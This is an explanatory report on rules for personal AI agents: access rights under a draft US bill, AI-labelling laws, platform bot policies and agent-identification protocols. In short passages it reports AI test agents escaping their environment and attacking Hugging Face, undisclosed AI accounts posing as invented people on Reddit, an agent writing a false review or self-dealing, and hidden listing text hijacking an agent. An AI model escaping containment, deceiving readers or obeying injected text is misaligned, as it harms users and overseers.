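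The agent would get no more access than its user has. If the marketplace allows Maria one review per purchase, her agent can post one. But the draft has no provision that settles how rules against AI-written posts would apply to agents. A social network might argue that such a rule binds Maria however she posts, and therefore binds her agent too. Maria might answer that a right to delegate her posts means very little if the network can reject everything her agent writes.

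Before using the interface, the agent's developer would have to register with the FTC, possibly by attesting that it meets the rules. The FTC, or an independent certifier that it recognises, would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist who builds a personal shopping agent would have to register, as would a large company like Meta.

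### What platforms could charge for and agents would owe

The platform could set thresholds for the frequency, volume and manner of an agent's requests, and charge the developer a fee for exceeding them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Fees and limits would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. The platform would have to publish them in advance, and a developer could ask the FTC to review them.

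A lot depends on where the marketplace sets the threshold, since an agent can load far more pages than a person does. If the threshold is near what one person would use, almost every agent pays. If it is near what a typical agent uses, the marketplace absorbs most of the cost and probably passes it on to sellers and shoppers. Either could count as "reasonable" until the FTC decides. It is also unclear whether Amazon could include lost advertising revenue in the cost of providing access.

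The draft also lists what agents would owe their users. An agent must follow Maria's directions and reasonable expectations, act with the care of a prudent person, and avoid foreseeable harm. It may not benefit itself at her expense. It may use her data only as needed for the task, and may not sell it or use it for advertising or profiling. It must keep real-time records that she can see, and it may not hand her authority to another company's agent unless she specifically agrees. Maria cannot waive any of this by clicking "accept", and the FTC could deregister a developer whose agents break the rules.

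Most of these duties are owed only to Maria. Suppose her agent writes in a review that the grinder has lasted a year, when she has owned it for two weeks. This doesn't obviously hurt her, but it misleads every shopper who reads the review. The draft gives those shoppers no claim against the agent or its developer, and doesn't require anyone to tell them that an agent wrote the review. The limits on data use protect more people, because they cover any information the agent sees while working for its user that is linked to a specific person, which would include messages from Maria's friends.

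### One refused agent

Suppose Maria replaces Muse with an agent from a five-person company. The company has registered and connected to a marketplace with 80 million American customers. The marketplace has set privacy and security standards for agents and filed them with the FTC, which has published them. One standard requires an agent to ask the customer before sending goods to a new address. On 1 March the marketplace discovers that the agent sent a grinder to Maria's sister without asking, and cuts off the agent's access.

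The marketplace must now tell the FTC why it refused the agent and tell the company why the agent failed. The FTC publishes the report with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. The company has 14 days to meet the standard, though Warner's draft brackets that number as provisional. The marketplace may keep the agent out until the company shows it has fixed the problem. If the company adds a confirmation step and demonstrates it on 9 March, Maria should have her agent back that day.

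The company might instead suspect that the refusal is a pretext, perhaps because the marketplace's own assistant ships to new addresses without asking. It could then appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the marketplace submitted. The last ground gives the company some protection, since it holds the marketplace to the evidence in its own report. But the draft sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't provide for access in the meantime, so a company this small might run out of money before it won.

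Maria has no appeal of her own. She can complain to the FTC, choose another agent or do the shopping herself.

A separate clause also gives the marketplace a quicker way to refuse. It can cut off an agent whose developer has not registered, an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or one whose user has withdrawn consent. The report, the 14 days and the appeal apply only to refusals under the security standards. A marketplace that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore prefer to allege repeated fraud, and the developer would have to rely on the FTC's general complaints procedure.

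### Objections

Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. The firm connects this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Warner cited the incident when he introduced the bill, but it is a poor guide to this proposal. The agents exploited security flaws and had no user's permission, so a right of delegation would not have affected whether they got in.

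A registered agent that causes harm is a more relevant danger. Warner's office defends registration by pointing to the quiz app that harvested Facebook data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But that app collected the data through Facebook's official interface, and Facebook knew who the developer was, which did not prevent the abuse. The draft's limits on data use would have been more useful, if somebody had checked whether developers obeyed them.

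Checking whether an agent serves its user may be the hardest part. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why. The draft calls only for records of actions, which are easier to produce, and Muse already gives its users a log. But a log of clicks will not show whether the agent chose a more expensive grinder because Maria values quietness or because the seller pays the agent's developer. Goodman expects it to be hard to distinguish honest misreadings of a user's preferences from self-dealing.

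Goodman also worries that the FTC could come under political pressure. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An FTC under such pressure could favour some developers when it decides who may register, and a platform could not then be required to admit the others.

The draft bill does not settle who pays for errors. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The loss could fall on her, the hotel, the platform or the developer. The bill also does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds its user. It would have the FTC convene a group of agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. Those proposals might reduce wrong bookings, but someone would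 still have to bear the loss from any that occur.

The draft also assumes that agents will use the new interface. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, it does not address an agent that takes over a browser and appears to the platform as the user herself. A platform could probably refuse such an agent if its developer had not registered, but it would first have to recognise the agent, which platforms already find difficult. Some developers would have a reason to stay in the browser, because the official interface brings fees, security standards and the risk that the FTC will strike them off the register. A developer that hopes to earn money from its users' data might accept slower, less reliable access through web pages to avoid these conditions.

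### Telephones and banks

Goodman compares the draft to the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had to let customers attach other companies' devices to the network. In the 1970s the commission added a registration scheme for such equipment, much as Warner would have the FTC register agents. But the telephone companies were regulated monopolies with a long-standing duty to serve the public, while Amazon, though large, has competitors that shoppers can use instead.

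Open banking is a closer precedent. Since 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required banks to let authorised outside companies read a customer's payment accounts and start payments from them if the customer consents. The outside company needs no contract with the bank. A bank may refuse access only for justified, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report the refusal to its regulator. Britain adopted the same rules while it was an EU member and kept them after leaving. Its competition authority also ordered the nine largest banks to build common interfaces.

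European regulators had to settle several questions that Warner's draft leaves open. An outside company may check a customer's account up to four times a day without her asking, or more often if the bank agrees. The company may sometimes use the customer's own online banking pages, for instance when the bank's interface for outside companies fails, but it must identify itself. If someone makes an unauthorised payment through an outside company, the bank refunds the customer at once and then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. Companies that start payments must carry insurance or a similar guarantee to cover this liability.

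A version of the refund rule would suit Maria if a thief took over her agent, but it would help her less if the agent chose badly. In open banking, the customer usually approves each payment herself, for a stated amount to a stated recipient, so the outside company has little discretion to misuse. Maria gave her agent a budget and let it choose. If it buys a noisy grinder within that budget, she probably authorised the payment, in which case the refund rule does not apply.

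Outside banking, no European or British law yet gives shoppers a general right to send an agent to a marketplace. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets customers of the largest platforms authorise another company to receive their data continuously, which would cover Maria's order history but not a purchase. Goodman notes that the Act's separate duties to make services work together have proved hard to enforce against Apple and Meta. In the United States, the Utah Legislature (2025) passed a bill requiring social media companies to build interfaces for sharing users' data, but not for acting on users' behalf.

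Britain has come closest to a wider right. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create schemes like open banking in other industries, including schemes that let an authorised company act for customers as well as read their data. Shoppers gain nothing from the Act until ministers write regulations for the kind of shop they use.

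## The view that automated accounts must be labelled

Under Warner's draft, shoppers might never learn that an agent wrote Maria's review. Supporters of labelling hold that these shoppers, like anyone else, are entitled to know when software is addressing them, no matter who sent it or how honest it is. Many supporters want the platform to show when this is happening.

Part of the argument for labelling is that it helps readers judge a message. A shopper who reads that a grinder is "loud, but it won't wake the children" assumes that someone has used it in a house with children. If software expanded that sentence from a few dictated words, the shopper should give it less weight. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a similar reason for the EU's labelling duties, that people who know they are dealing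 with AI can decide how far to rely on it. The Commission also mentions fraud, impersonation and manipulation at scale. Scale matters because forty good reviews suggest forty satisfied buyers, even though one operator with a few agents can write that many in an afternoon.

Some people simply resent the pretence. Instagram told its creators that users "don’t like seeing a profile that seems human" and later learning that AI generated the person in it, according to Android Central's *Is it AI?*

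The platform seems the natural party to apply the label because it controls the page and can put the same words in the same spot for every agent, whichever company built it. A developer can make its agent sign its posts, but the operator can delete the signature before anyone sees it. However, the platform often doesn't know which posts came from an agent, while the developer and the operator do. Labelling laws differ mainly in whether they bind the platform, the developer or the operator.

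In its standard *F13. Automated software agents (“bots”)*, Ranking Digital Rights, a group that grades technology companies on users' rights, wants each platform to require labels on all content and accounts "produced, disseminated or operated with the assistance of a bot". It also wants platforms to explain how they enforce the rule and publish figures on the accounts and posts they restrict. The standard defines a bot as an account where people are responsible for almost none of the activity, but "assistance" could cover even a person who writes her own posts and uses software to schedule them.

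### Content, accounts and conversations

People use "AI label" for three kinds of disclosure, and a rule that requires one may not cover the others. A label on content describes a single post, for instance by stating that software made the picture or wrote the text. A label on an account describes who or what usually posts from it. A notice during a conversation tells one person that the other party is software.

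Account labels, content labels and notices to the other party suit different situations. Maria types most of her own marketplace reviews, but her agent wrote the one about a grinder and negotiated with the seller when he offered a partial refund. A content label would be accurate on that one review. The seller needed a notice that he was bargaining with software, because he may have thought he was bargaining with a customer. An account label would mislead readers, since it would also mark the reviews Maria typed herself. On a weather account that automatically reposts bulletins by human forecasters, an account label is accurate but a content label is not, because people wrote the bulletins.

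Platforms that label content must also decide how much AI use warrants a label. Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts in May 2024 and found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised its creators. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was accurate on more posts but less informative.

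### Binding the person who runs the bot

California passed its bot law in 2018, after Russian accounts had posed as Americans during the 2016 election. The law defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the activity does not come from a person, and Ranking Digital Rights uses the same definition. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The statute sets no penalty, but public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. The bot law expressly places no duty on platforms.

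The law does cover some agent accounts that post only text, but not many. Maria's account falls outside the definition because she does most of the posting and isn't trying to deceive anyone. A seller who runs 200 agent accounts to praise his own grinder is clearly covered. Most agent accounts fall between these two cases, and the law places no requirements on an automated account that argues about football or offers strangers medical advice, as long as it isn't selling anything or seeking votes.

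The law is this narrow in large part because of concerns about free speech. An early version of the bill would have made platforms accept and investigate reports of unlabelled bots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that platforms would mistakenly label or delete real people's accounts, and that those people might have to give up their anonymity to prove they were human. Legislators removed those duties. American courts strongly protect anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

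An "automated" label does little damage to anonymity because it identifies nobody. The damage comes when a person mistaken for software has to appeal. How serious it is depends on how often platforms make this mistake and on whether she can prove she is human without revealing her identity.

Another objection is that a compulsory label makes people say something they would rather not. Artists have used bots for parody, as Ranking Digital Rights points out, and a parodist may fairly complain that a label spoils the joke. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court has let states require plain factual statements in advertising to prevent deception, but it gives political and artistic speech far more protection. California's rule about sales is therefore fairly easy to defend. Its rule about votes is less secure, though the requirement of intent to deceive helps. A law that required a label on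 every automated account, whatever it posted, would be much harder to defend in an American court.

### Binding the developer

The EU imposes most of its duties on the companies that build AI systems. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms, even though the EU postponed other parts of the Act. Article 50 has separate rules for conversations and for content.

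The conversation rule requires developers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) pointed out in April that the Act never defines "agent" and that EU officials had issued no guidance on agents specifically. The European Commission's July guidelines fill some of that gap. They count agents that manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or make purchases as covered by the rule, and their examples include AI bots on social networks. A developer that cannot predict whether its agent will interact with a person should build the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

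One prominent notice at the start of an exchange is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The agent should also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. The developer has a duty to ensure disclosure even if a human could have checked the message, but not if a human properly reviewed and sent it.

An agent account that replies to people in plain text therefore falls within Article 50. A single review is less clearly covered, because the Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange but also says that AI content which prompts a human response can count. If the seller answers the review and the agent writes back, there is little doubt that Article 50 applies.

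Developers must put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and must supply a way to detect the mark. Correcting Maria's spelling, translating her remarks from Spanish, or using assistive technology to turn a disabled person's own input into speech would not require a mark. These exceptions address a reasonable worry that labels would stigmatise people who need help to write. Turning a few words into three paragraphs goes well beyond these exceptions, so the developer of Maria's agent would have to mark the review.

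Shoppers can't see a machine-readable mark, though. The marketplace would have to detect it and tell them, which the AI Act doesn't require. In the Commission's view, a platform that only carries other people's AI content has no duties under Article 50, but the Commission "strongly encourages" it to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. The Digital Services Act goes a little further for the largest platforms. It lists prominent markings on realistic fakes as one possible way to reduce serious risks, but only for images, audio and video, not text.

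An amending law gave developers until 2 December to mark the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). OpenAI released Dots after 2 August, so it could claim the extension only if Dots count as part of ChatGPT. The extension did not apply to the conversation rule.

Article 50 also requires the organisation using the AI to visibly label deepfakes and text published to inform people about matters of public interest. If a company's agent posts a summary of a town council's decision, the company must label it unless a human has checked the substance, including the facts, rather than just the grammar, and someone takes editorial responsibility.

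These duties do not apply to Maria, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If her agent adds "written with AI" to the review and she deletes the line before the review goes up, neither she nor the marketplace has broken the AI Act. The developer probably has not either, if it built the agent properly. A visible label on an ordinary person's text posts therefore depends on that person's goodwill or the platform's rules.

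Those the Act binds can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who believes that a developer or a company has broken Article 50 can complain to a national regulator.

The anonymity objection applies here too. The Commission wants agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This is sensible when Maria's agent negotiates a refund, since the seller needs to know whom he is paying. On a social network, it could unmask someone who posts under a pseudonym merely because she used an agent. Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption until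 every language version was ready.

The Commission takes nearly the opposite position on machine-readable marks. It explains that the marks concern how the content was made, and that developers should not process information about who made it. As a workable compromise, an agent could name its user when someone is about to make a deal with that user, and otherwise disclose only that it is an agent. Regulators could accept that without changing the Act.

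### Binding the platform

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require far more of platforms. A platform must check whether an uploaded file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, identifies it as AI-generated. If it does, the platform must add a visible label. If it does not, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users must declare AI content, and platforms must give them a way to do so.

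The measures cover text as well as images, audio and video, so posts from a text-only agent account need labels, although the account itself does not. They also require developers to add visible and hidden labels. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the developer must keep a record for at least six months and explain the user's duty to declare the output. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content, and must check its labelling. The measures set no fines of their own, so regulators punish violations under existing laws.

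Text is the difficult case because words pasted into a review form carry no metadata. If Maria doesn't declare her agent's work, a platform in China has to guess from the writing, and a wrong guess can put a "suspected" label on text that a person wrote entirely themselves. Anonymity is a weaker objection in China only because platforms there already have to verify users' real identities.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. A social media platform with more than five million registered users in the country must now ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check their answers, and label the content if it is. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its liability shield, which may deter it more than a fine would. But the rules define synthetic content as audio, images or video that could pass for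 a real person or event, so they don't cover an agent that only writes text.

From 1 January 2027, changes to California's AI Transparency Act will place duties on social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for provenance data, which records where a file came from and whether AI made or altered it. They must tell users when the data shows that AI generated the content, let users inspect the data, and not knowingly remove it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A marketplace like Maria's isn't clearly covered. Even on a social network, typed text rarely carries provenance data, so a text-only agent account would hardly ever trigger the duty to tell users.

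India and California, the two democracies that place labelling duties directly on platforms, wrote these rules mainly to address deepfakes, so the rules don't cover an agent that argues, reviews or sells in plain text. California's older bot law covers some of those agents but places no duty on the platform.

Requiring platforms to label posts raises the compelled-speech objection again, since the platform must put words next to someone else's post. A 2024 California law would have made large platforms remove some deceptive election deepfakes and label others, but in August 2025 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred the state from enforcing it against the platforms that had sued. The 2027 duties are lighter, because the platform passes on data that a developer attached and does not have to judge whether a post is deceptive. That difference may be enough for the duties to survive a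 lawsuit from a platform.

### What platforms require on their own

In the meantime, platforms' own rules determine most of what readers see. X's *Automation rules* (2026) deal with permission more than labelling. Anyone running an AI bot that replies to posts needs X's written approval first. Even then, the bot may reply only to people who have asked for replies or clearly shown that they want them, and only once per interaction. X forbids all automated likes. It can hide an offender's posts from search or suspend the account, and it holds the owner responsible for whatever an application does with the account.

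X's automation rules forbid developers to "surprise or mislead users", but don't require them to label an account. In its developer policy, X has long asked people who run bots to identify them as bots, for instance in the profile. X learns from the approval process that an agent is at work, but the person reading the reply does not.

X also forbids automation that uses its website instead of its official interface, and warns that this may lead to permanent suspension. If Maria's agent posts to X as her through a browser, she could lose her account, even if every post is labelled as written by an agent.

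In 2026 Meta moved from optional labels to penalties. Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May and said that using it would not affect how widely the app recommended an account. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* observed that a company that wanted to build trust could make the label compulsory or limit the reach of accounts that declined it. At the end of August Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and began limiting the reach of accounts that feature AI-generated people without it, as Clarke (2026) reported in *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. Such an account becomes "non-recommendable", which also hurts its chances of earning money, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators who appear as themselves but use AI tools don't need the label.

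Bell (2026), in *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account*, noted that the August change left other low-quality AI content alone. Meta addressed more of that content with a new rule on 2 December. It already required labels on realistic AI video and audio, but had told users that images did not need them. The new rule extends the requirement to photorealistic images and took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

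Meta requires the person who posts AI-generated content to label it. When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it limits the post's reach and notifies the poster, who can add the label or ask for a review. It stops recommending accounts that repeatedly post unlabelled content. Facebook pages built around an AI-generated person now carry the label "AI-generated Page". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce all this well, because it has failed to remove so much realistic and harmful AI video from its platforms.

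Both of Meta's rules depend on what people see or hear, not on who or what runs the account. A woman who generates pictures of an imaginary model and posts them all by hand needs the label, but an agent that writes text posts all day under a real man's photograph does not. Losing recommendations, the penalty, matters to an influencer who wants an audience. It matters less to an agent that replies under other people's posts or sends private messages, because it can reach people without being recommended to them.

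Other platforms rely more on labelling the account.

| Platform | Who applies the label | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit, which announced an "App" label for registered automated accounts in March 2026. Individual communities can add disclosure rules | Reddit may ask an account that behaves like software to show that a human is behind it. Moderators can remove posts that break a community's rules |
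| Bluesky | The operator, by choice. Independent labelling services can also label accounts for users who subscribe to them | Bluesky may take down a bot that contacts people who have not asked for it, labelled or not |
| Mastodon | The operator, by ticking a box that marks the account as automated | It depends on the server, whose administrators can limit or suspend the account |
| Discord | Discord, automatically, on the separate type of account that bots must use | Discord may close an ordinary user account that software is running |
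| English Wikipedia | The operator, who must use a separate account, name it as a bot and get approval from other editors | Administrators can block the account |

Discord and Wikipedia probably have the most dependable labels in the table for software that follows the rules. Both require automated software to use its own account, so the label doesn't have to cover a mixture of human and machine activity, and readers can tell a bot's posts from those of the person who runs it. This requirement restricts personal agents. Maria could not have hers post to Discord from her own account, even with a label on every message. A right of delegation like the one in Warner's bill would conflict with the requirement on any platform large enough for the bill to cover.

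Unlabelled AI accounts can go unnoticed for months. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months, some of them as invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The community's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them in March 2025.

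## How an agent identifies itself and how a platform limits it

The Zurich accounts went unnoticed for months because a Reddit comment doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. A platform has to identify agents before it can label them, admit them or cap their activity. The methods for identifying them differ mainly in how much the platform has to accept without proof.

### User-agent strings and robots.txt

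The user-agent string is the weakest method of identification because the visitor writes it. A scraper can copy the string of Google's crawler, and an agent can copy Chrome's. The agent may have an honest reason to do so. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. The site then has to use the same string to decide how to display the page and to identify the visitor.

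The robots.txt file depends on the same names, but nothing forces a bot to check the file for its name and obey the rules. The standard for these files, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2022, says the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Developers also disagree about whether the file applies to agents. Amazon's file lists ChatGPT-User, but OpenAI's documentation says robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user starts each visit.

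Network addresses are harder to fake. If a visitor claims to be Google's crawler, a site can check whether it comes from an address that Google has published. This check works less well for agents, which often run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company owns the addresses, shares them among customers and reassigns them over time. A list of approved addresses is out of date within a week, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

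### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth lets a visitor prove its identity with a cryptographic signature instead of just stating it. The visitor signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

1. The agent's developer has already created the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. Before requesting the listing, the agent's software assembles a short text. The text contains the marketplace's domain, the address where the developer publishes its keys, the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
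3. The software signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
4. The marketplace reads the developer's address in the request and fetches the public key from it. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't have to fetch the key again for every page.
5. The marketplace rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.

An impostor can put the developer's address in its own request but cannot make a signature that matches the key published there. The check can find a request verified or invalid, or leave it unverified because the marketplace could not get the key, perhaps during an outage at the developer. Meunier and Major advise sites to keep unverified requests separate from invalid ones, since failing to get the key is not evidence of bad intent.

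A developer can choose to have the signature cover only the marketplace's domain and the address of the developer's keys. Anyone who intercepts that request can reuse the signature for any other page on the marketplace until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The signature also doesn't cover the body of a request, which would contain the text of Maria's review, unless the developer adds a digest of the body and signs that too.

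A valid signature proves that someone who holds the developer's key signed the request. It does not show who is operating the agent, whether that person means well or whether Maria agreed to anything. Some of these omissions are deliberate. Meunier and Major prefer keys that stand for a company or a role because, they warn, a key tied to one person would let sites track that person.

The protocol also does not stop a developer with a bad reputation from abandoning its address and setting up another. Meunier and Major say they designed it for honest developers who want sites to recognise their clients. They add that a site can learn nothing from a missing signature, because people's browsers do not sign requests either.

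Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and companies began using it well before an IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, while Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the work experimental and tells sites to keep checking network addresses. Amazon, which accuses other companies' agents of hiding, sells a cloud service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, that signs the agents' browser traffic. All AgentCore customers currently share one key, so a site cannot tell from the signature whether a customer is careful or careless. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

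### Visa's register of approved agents

Web Bot Auth lets a marketplace recognise a developer but doesn't show whether that developer can be trusted. Payment companies have offered to make that assessment. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, in October 2025, and Mastercard has a similar scheme called Agent Pay.

The merchant's part is nearly the same as before. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, it rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. But the merchant, or a company that handles its traffic, also checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, so a stranger can't pass the check just by publishing a key on a new website.

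The agent also indicates that it intends to look at a product or buy one, and sends data showing whether its user already has an account with the merchant. It can include payment details. This information helps a shop tell a buyer from a crawler, although an agent that states an intention to buy may still leave without buying. It doesn't help a social network, because agents go there to post, not to buy.

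The register lets Visa decide which agents to trust, so thousands of merchants don't each have to. A small shop no longer needs to investigate every agent that visits. But this also gives a single card network influence over which agents can shop easily, and a five-person developer that Visa rejects may struggle to persuade merchants one at a time to accept its agent.

Visa has given the scheme a wide reach, at least nominally. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Visa's connection to ChatGPT was meant to let agents buy from about 175 million merchants, and that Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay had joined the protocol. The merchant figure probably includes every merchant that accepts Visa cards, and far fewer are likely to be checking agents' signatures.

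### One visit under the Personal Agent Protocol

A marketplace may trust an agent's developer and still not know what Maria has allowed her agent to do. Delegated sign-in addresses this problem, and people already use it when they let a calendar app read their email without giving the app their password. The usual standard is OAuth, in which the account's owner signs in directly with the service, which then gives the app a limited credential.

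On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, which uses OAuth. Its website describes the present situation as "all or nothing" because either a company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the user and can do anything she can. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by the independent tracker poppy.md, concludes that Poppy's particular contribution is to settle whether, and how far, a customer has let an agent act on her account.

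Suppose Maria asks her agent to exchange her noisy grinder for a quieter one, and the marketplace supports the protocol. The agent first fetches a file named poppy.json from a fixed address on the marketplace's site. The file lists the company's name, the ways an agent can reach it, and the permissions an agent can request, known as scopes. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026) reproduces a sample file from version 1.0, in which the scope "orders:read" lets an agent see a customer's orders and returns. "orders:write" lets it exchange or return items, and the file marks such changes as irreversible. A separate scope covers saved addresses.

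The agent starts by browsing as a guest. It can read the returns policy and check whether the quieter grinder is in stock, and the marketplace doesn't need to know who it is acting for.

The agent needs access to Maria's account to find her order, so it sends her to the marketplace's sign-in page. She types her password there, where the agent can't see it, and chooses what to allow. In the October draft, she could choose between read-only and write access. Version 1.0 lets each company define its own permissions, called scopes, so Maria can let the agent view and change her orders but refuse it access to her addresses. A company can also let the agent sign in with her email address and password. That is quicker, but the agent's developer then handles her password, which was one of Amazon's complaints about Muse.

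Once Maria has signed in, the marketplace issues her agent a session token, a short-lived signed credential that the agent attaches to its requests. If part of the job requires an ordinary web page, the agent's browser proves that it belongs to the same session, and the marketplace applies the same permissions there. Maria has given the agent permission to arrange the exchange but not to change her delivery address, so the marketplace should refuse if text hidden in a listing tricks the agent into trying to change it. If the agent were using her ordinary signed-in session, these permissions would not restrict it.

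The agent keeps its access until Maria or the marketplace revokes it, according to the Personal Agent Protocol website. Maria does not have to change her password or sign out of her own devices, and the marketplace can cut off the agent without locking her out. A session token issued before the revocation may keep working until it expires, depending on how the marketplace checks tokens, which is a good reason to make them short-lived. Revocation also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, so if it has exchanged the grinder for the wrong model, Maria still has to sort that out.

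### Version 1.0 and its gaps

Sierra and Meta released version 1.0 of the protocol on 13 November 2026. It had gone through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026).

Adoption looks fast, though not every company involved has necessarily built anything. Park relays Sierra's announcement that every Shopify shop now publishes a poppy.json file automatically, that Muse looks for the file first on every site it visits, and that more than 100 companies are "design partners", a label that does not require a working product. Sierra presented three companies as using the protocol. Mercury, a financial technology company, lets agents check balances and request payments, subject to the account's usual approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, but its customers cannot yet complete a purchase without leaving the conversation.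 Synchrony, a lender, was only exploring what it might offer.

Park also looked at live files on 17 November. The three Shopify shops he checked, and Mercury, were still publishing version 0.4, which an agent built only for the new version, 1.0, could not have used. Four sites are a small sample, and companies may well have updated since, but for now "every Shopify shop" is a better measure of how many files exist than of how many agents can use them.

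Version 1.0 also lacks some features that matter for shopping, including signed approvals, payments tied to an approval, and push notifications, which are still on the roadmap. Suppose Maria tells her agent it may buy a $90 grinder. Unless the marketplace asks her itself, it has to rely on the agent's report that she agreed to that grinder at that price. If she later denies it, neither side has a signed record to settle the dispute. The lack of a record is a much more serious problem for a flight or a bank transfer than for a grinder.

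Amazon is the most important company missing from the protocol. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) reports that OpenAI was among the partners in October, but Amazon, Google and Anthropic were not. Even if Amazon joined, the protocol would not oblige it to admit Muse. Each company decides which agents to accept and what they may do, and can block them all. The protocol makes it practical for a platform to offer limited access, but does not settle whether the platform owes anyone that access.

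### What a platform learns from each method

An agent can use several of these methods at once, for example by signing its requests while holding a session token from Maria's sign-in.

| Method | Which company or software | Which user | What authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Whatever the visitor claims | Nothing | Nothing |
| Web Bot Auth | The web address that published the key, usually the developer's | Nothing | Nothing |
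| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent on Visa's register | Whether the agent's user is an existing customer, from data the agent sends | A stated intention to browse or buy |
| Personal Agent Protocol, after sign-in | The agent that holds the session | The account that signed in | The scopes that the account holder approved |

Even the stronger methods of identification have limits. Web Bot Auth can distinguish two agents from the same developer only if the developer gives each its own key, as Meunier and Major advise. A sign-in proves that somebody had the right password, but that person may have stolen it.

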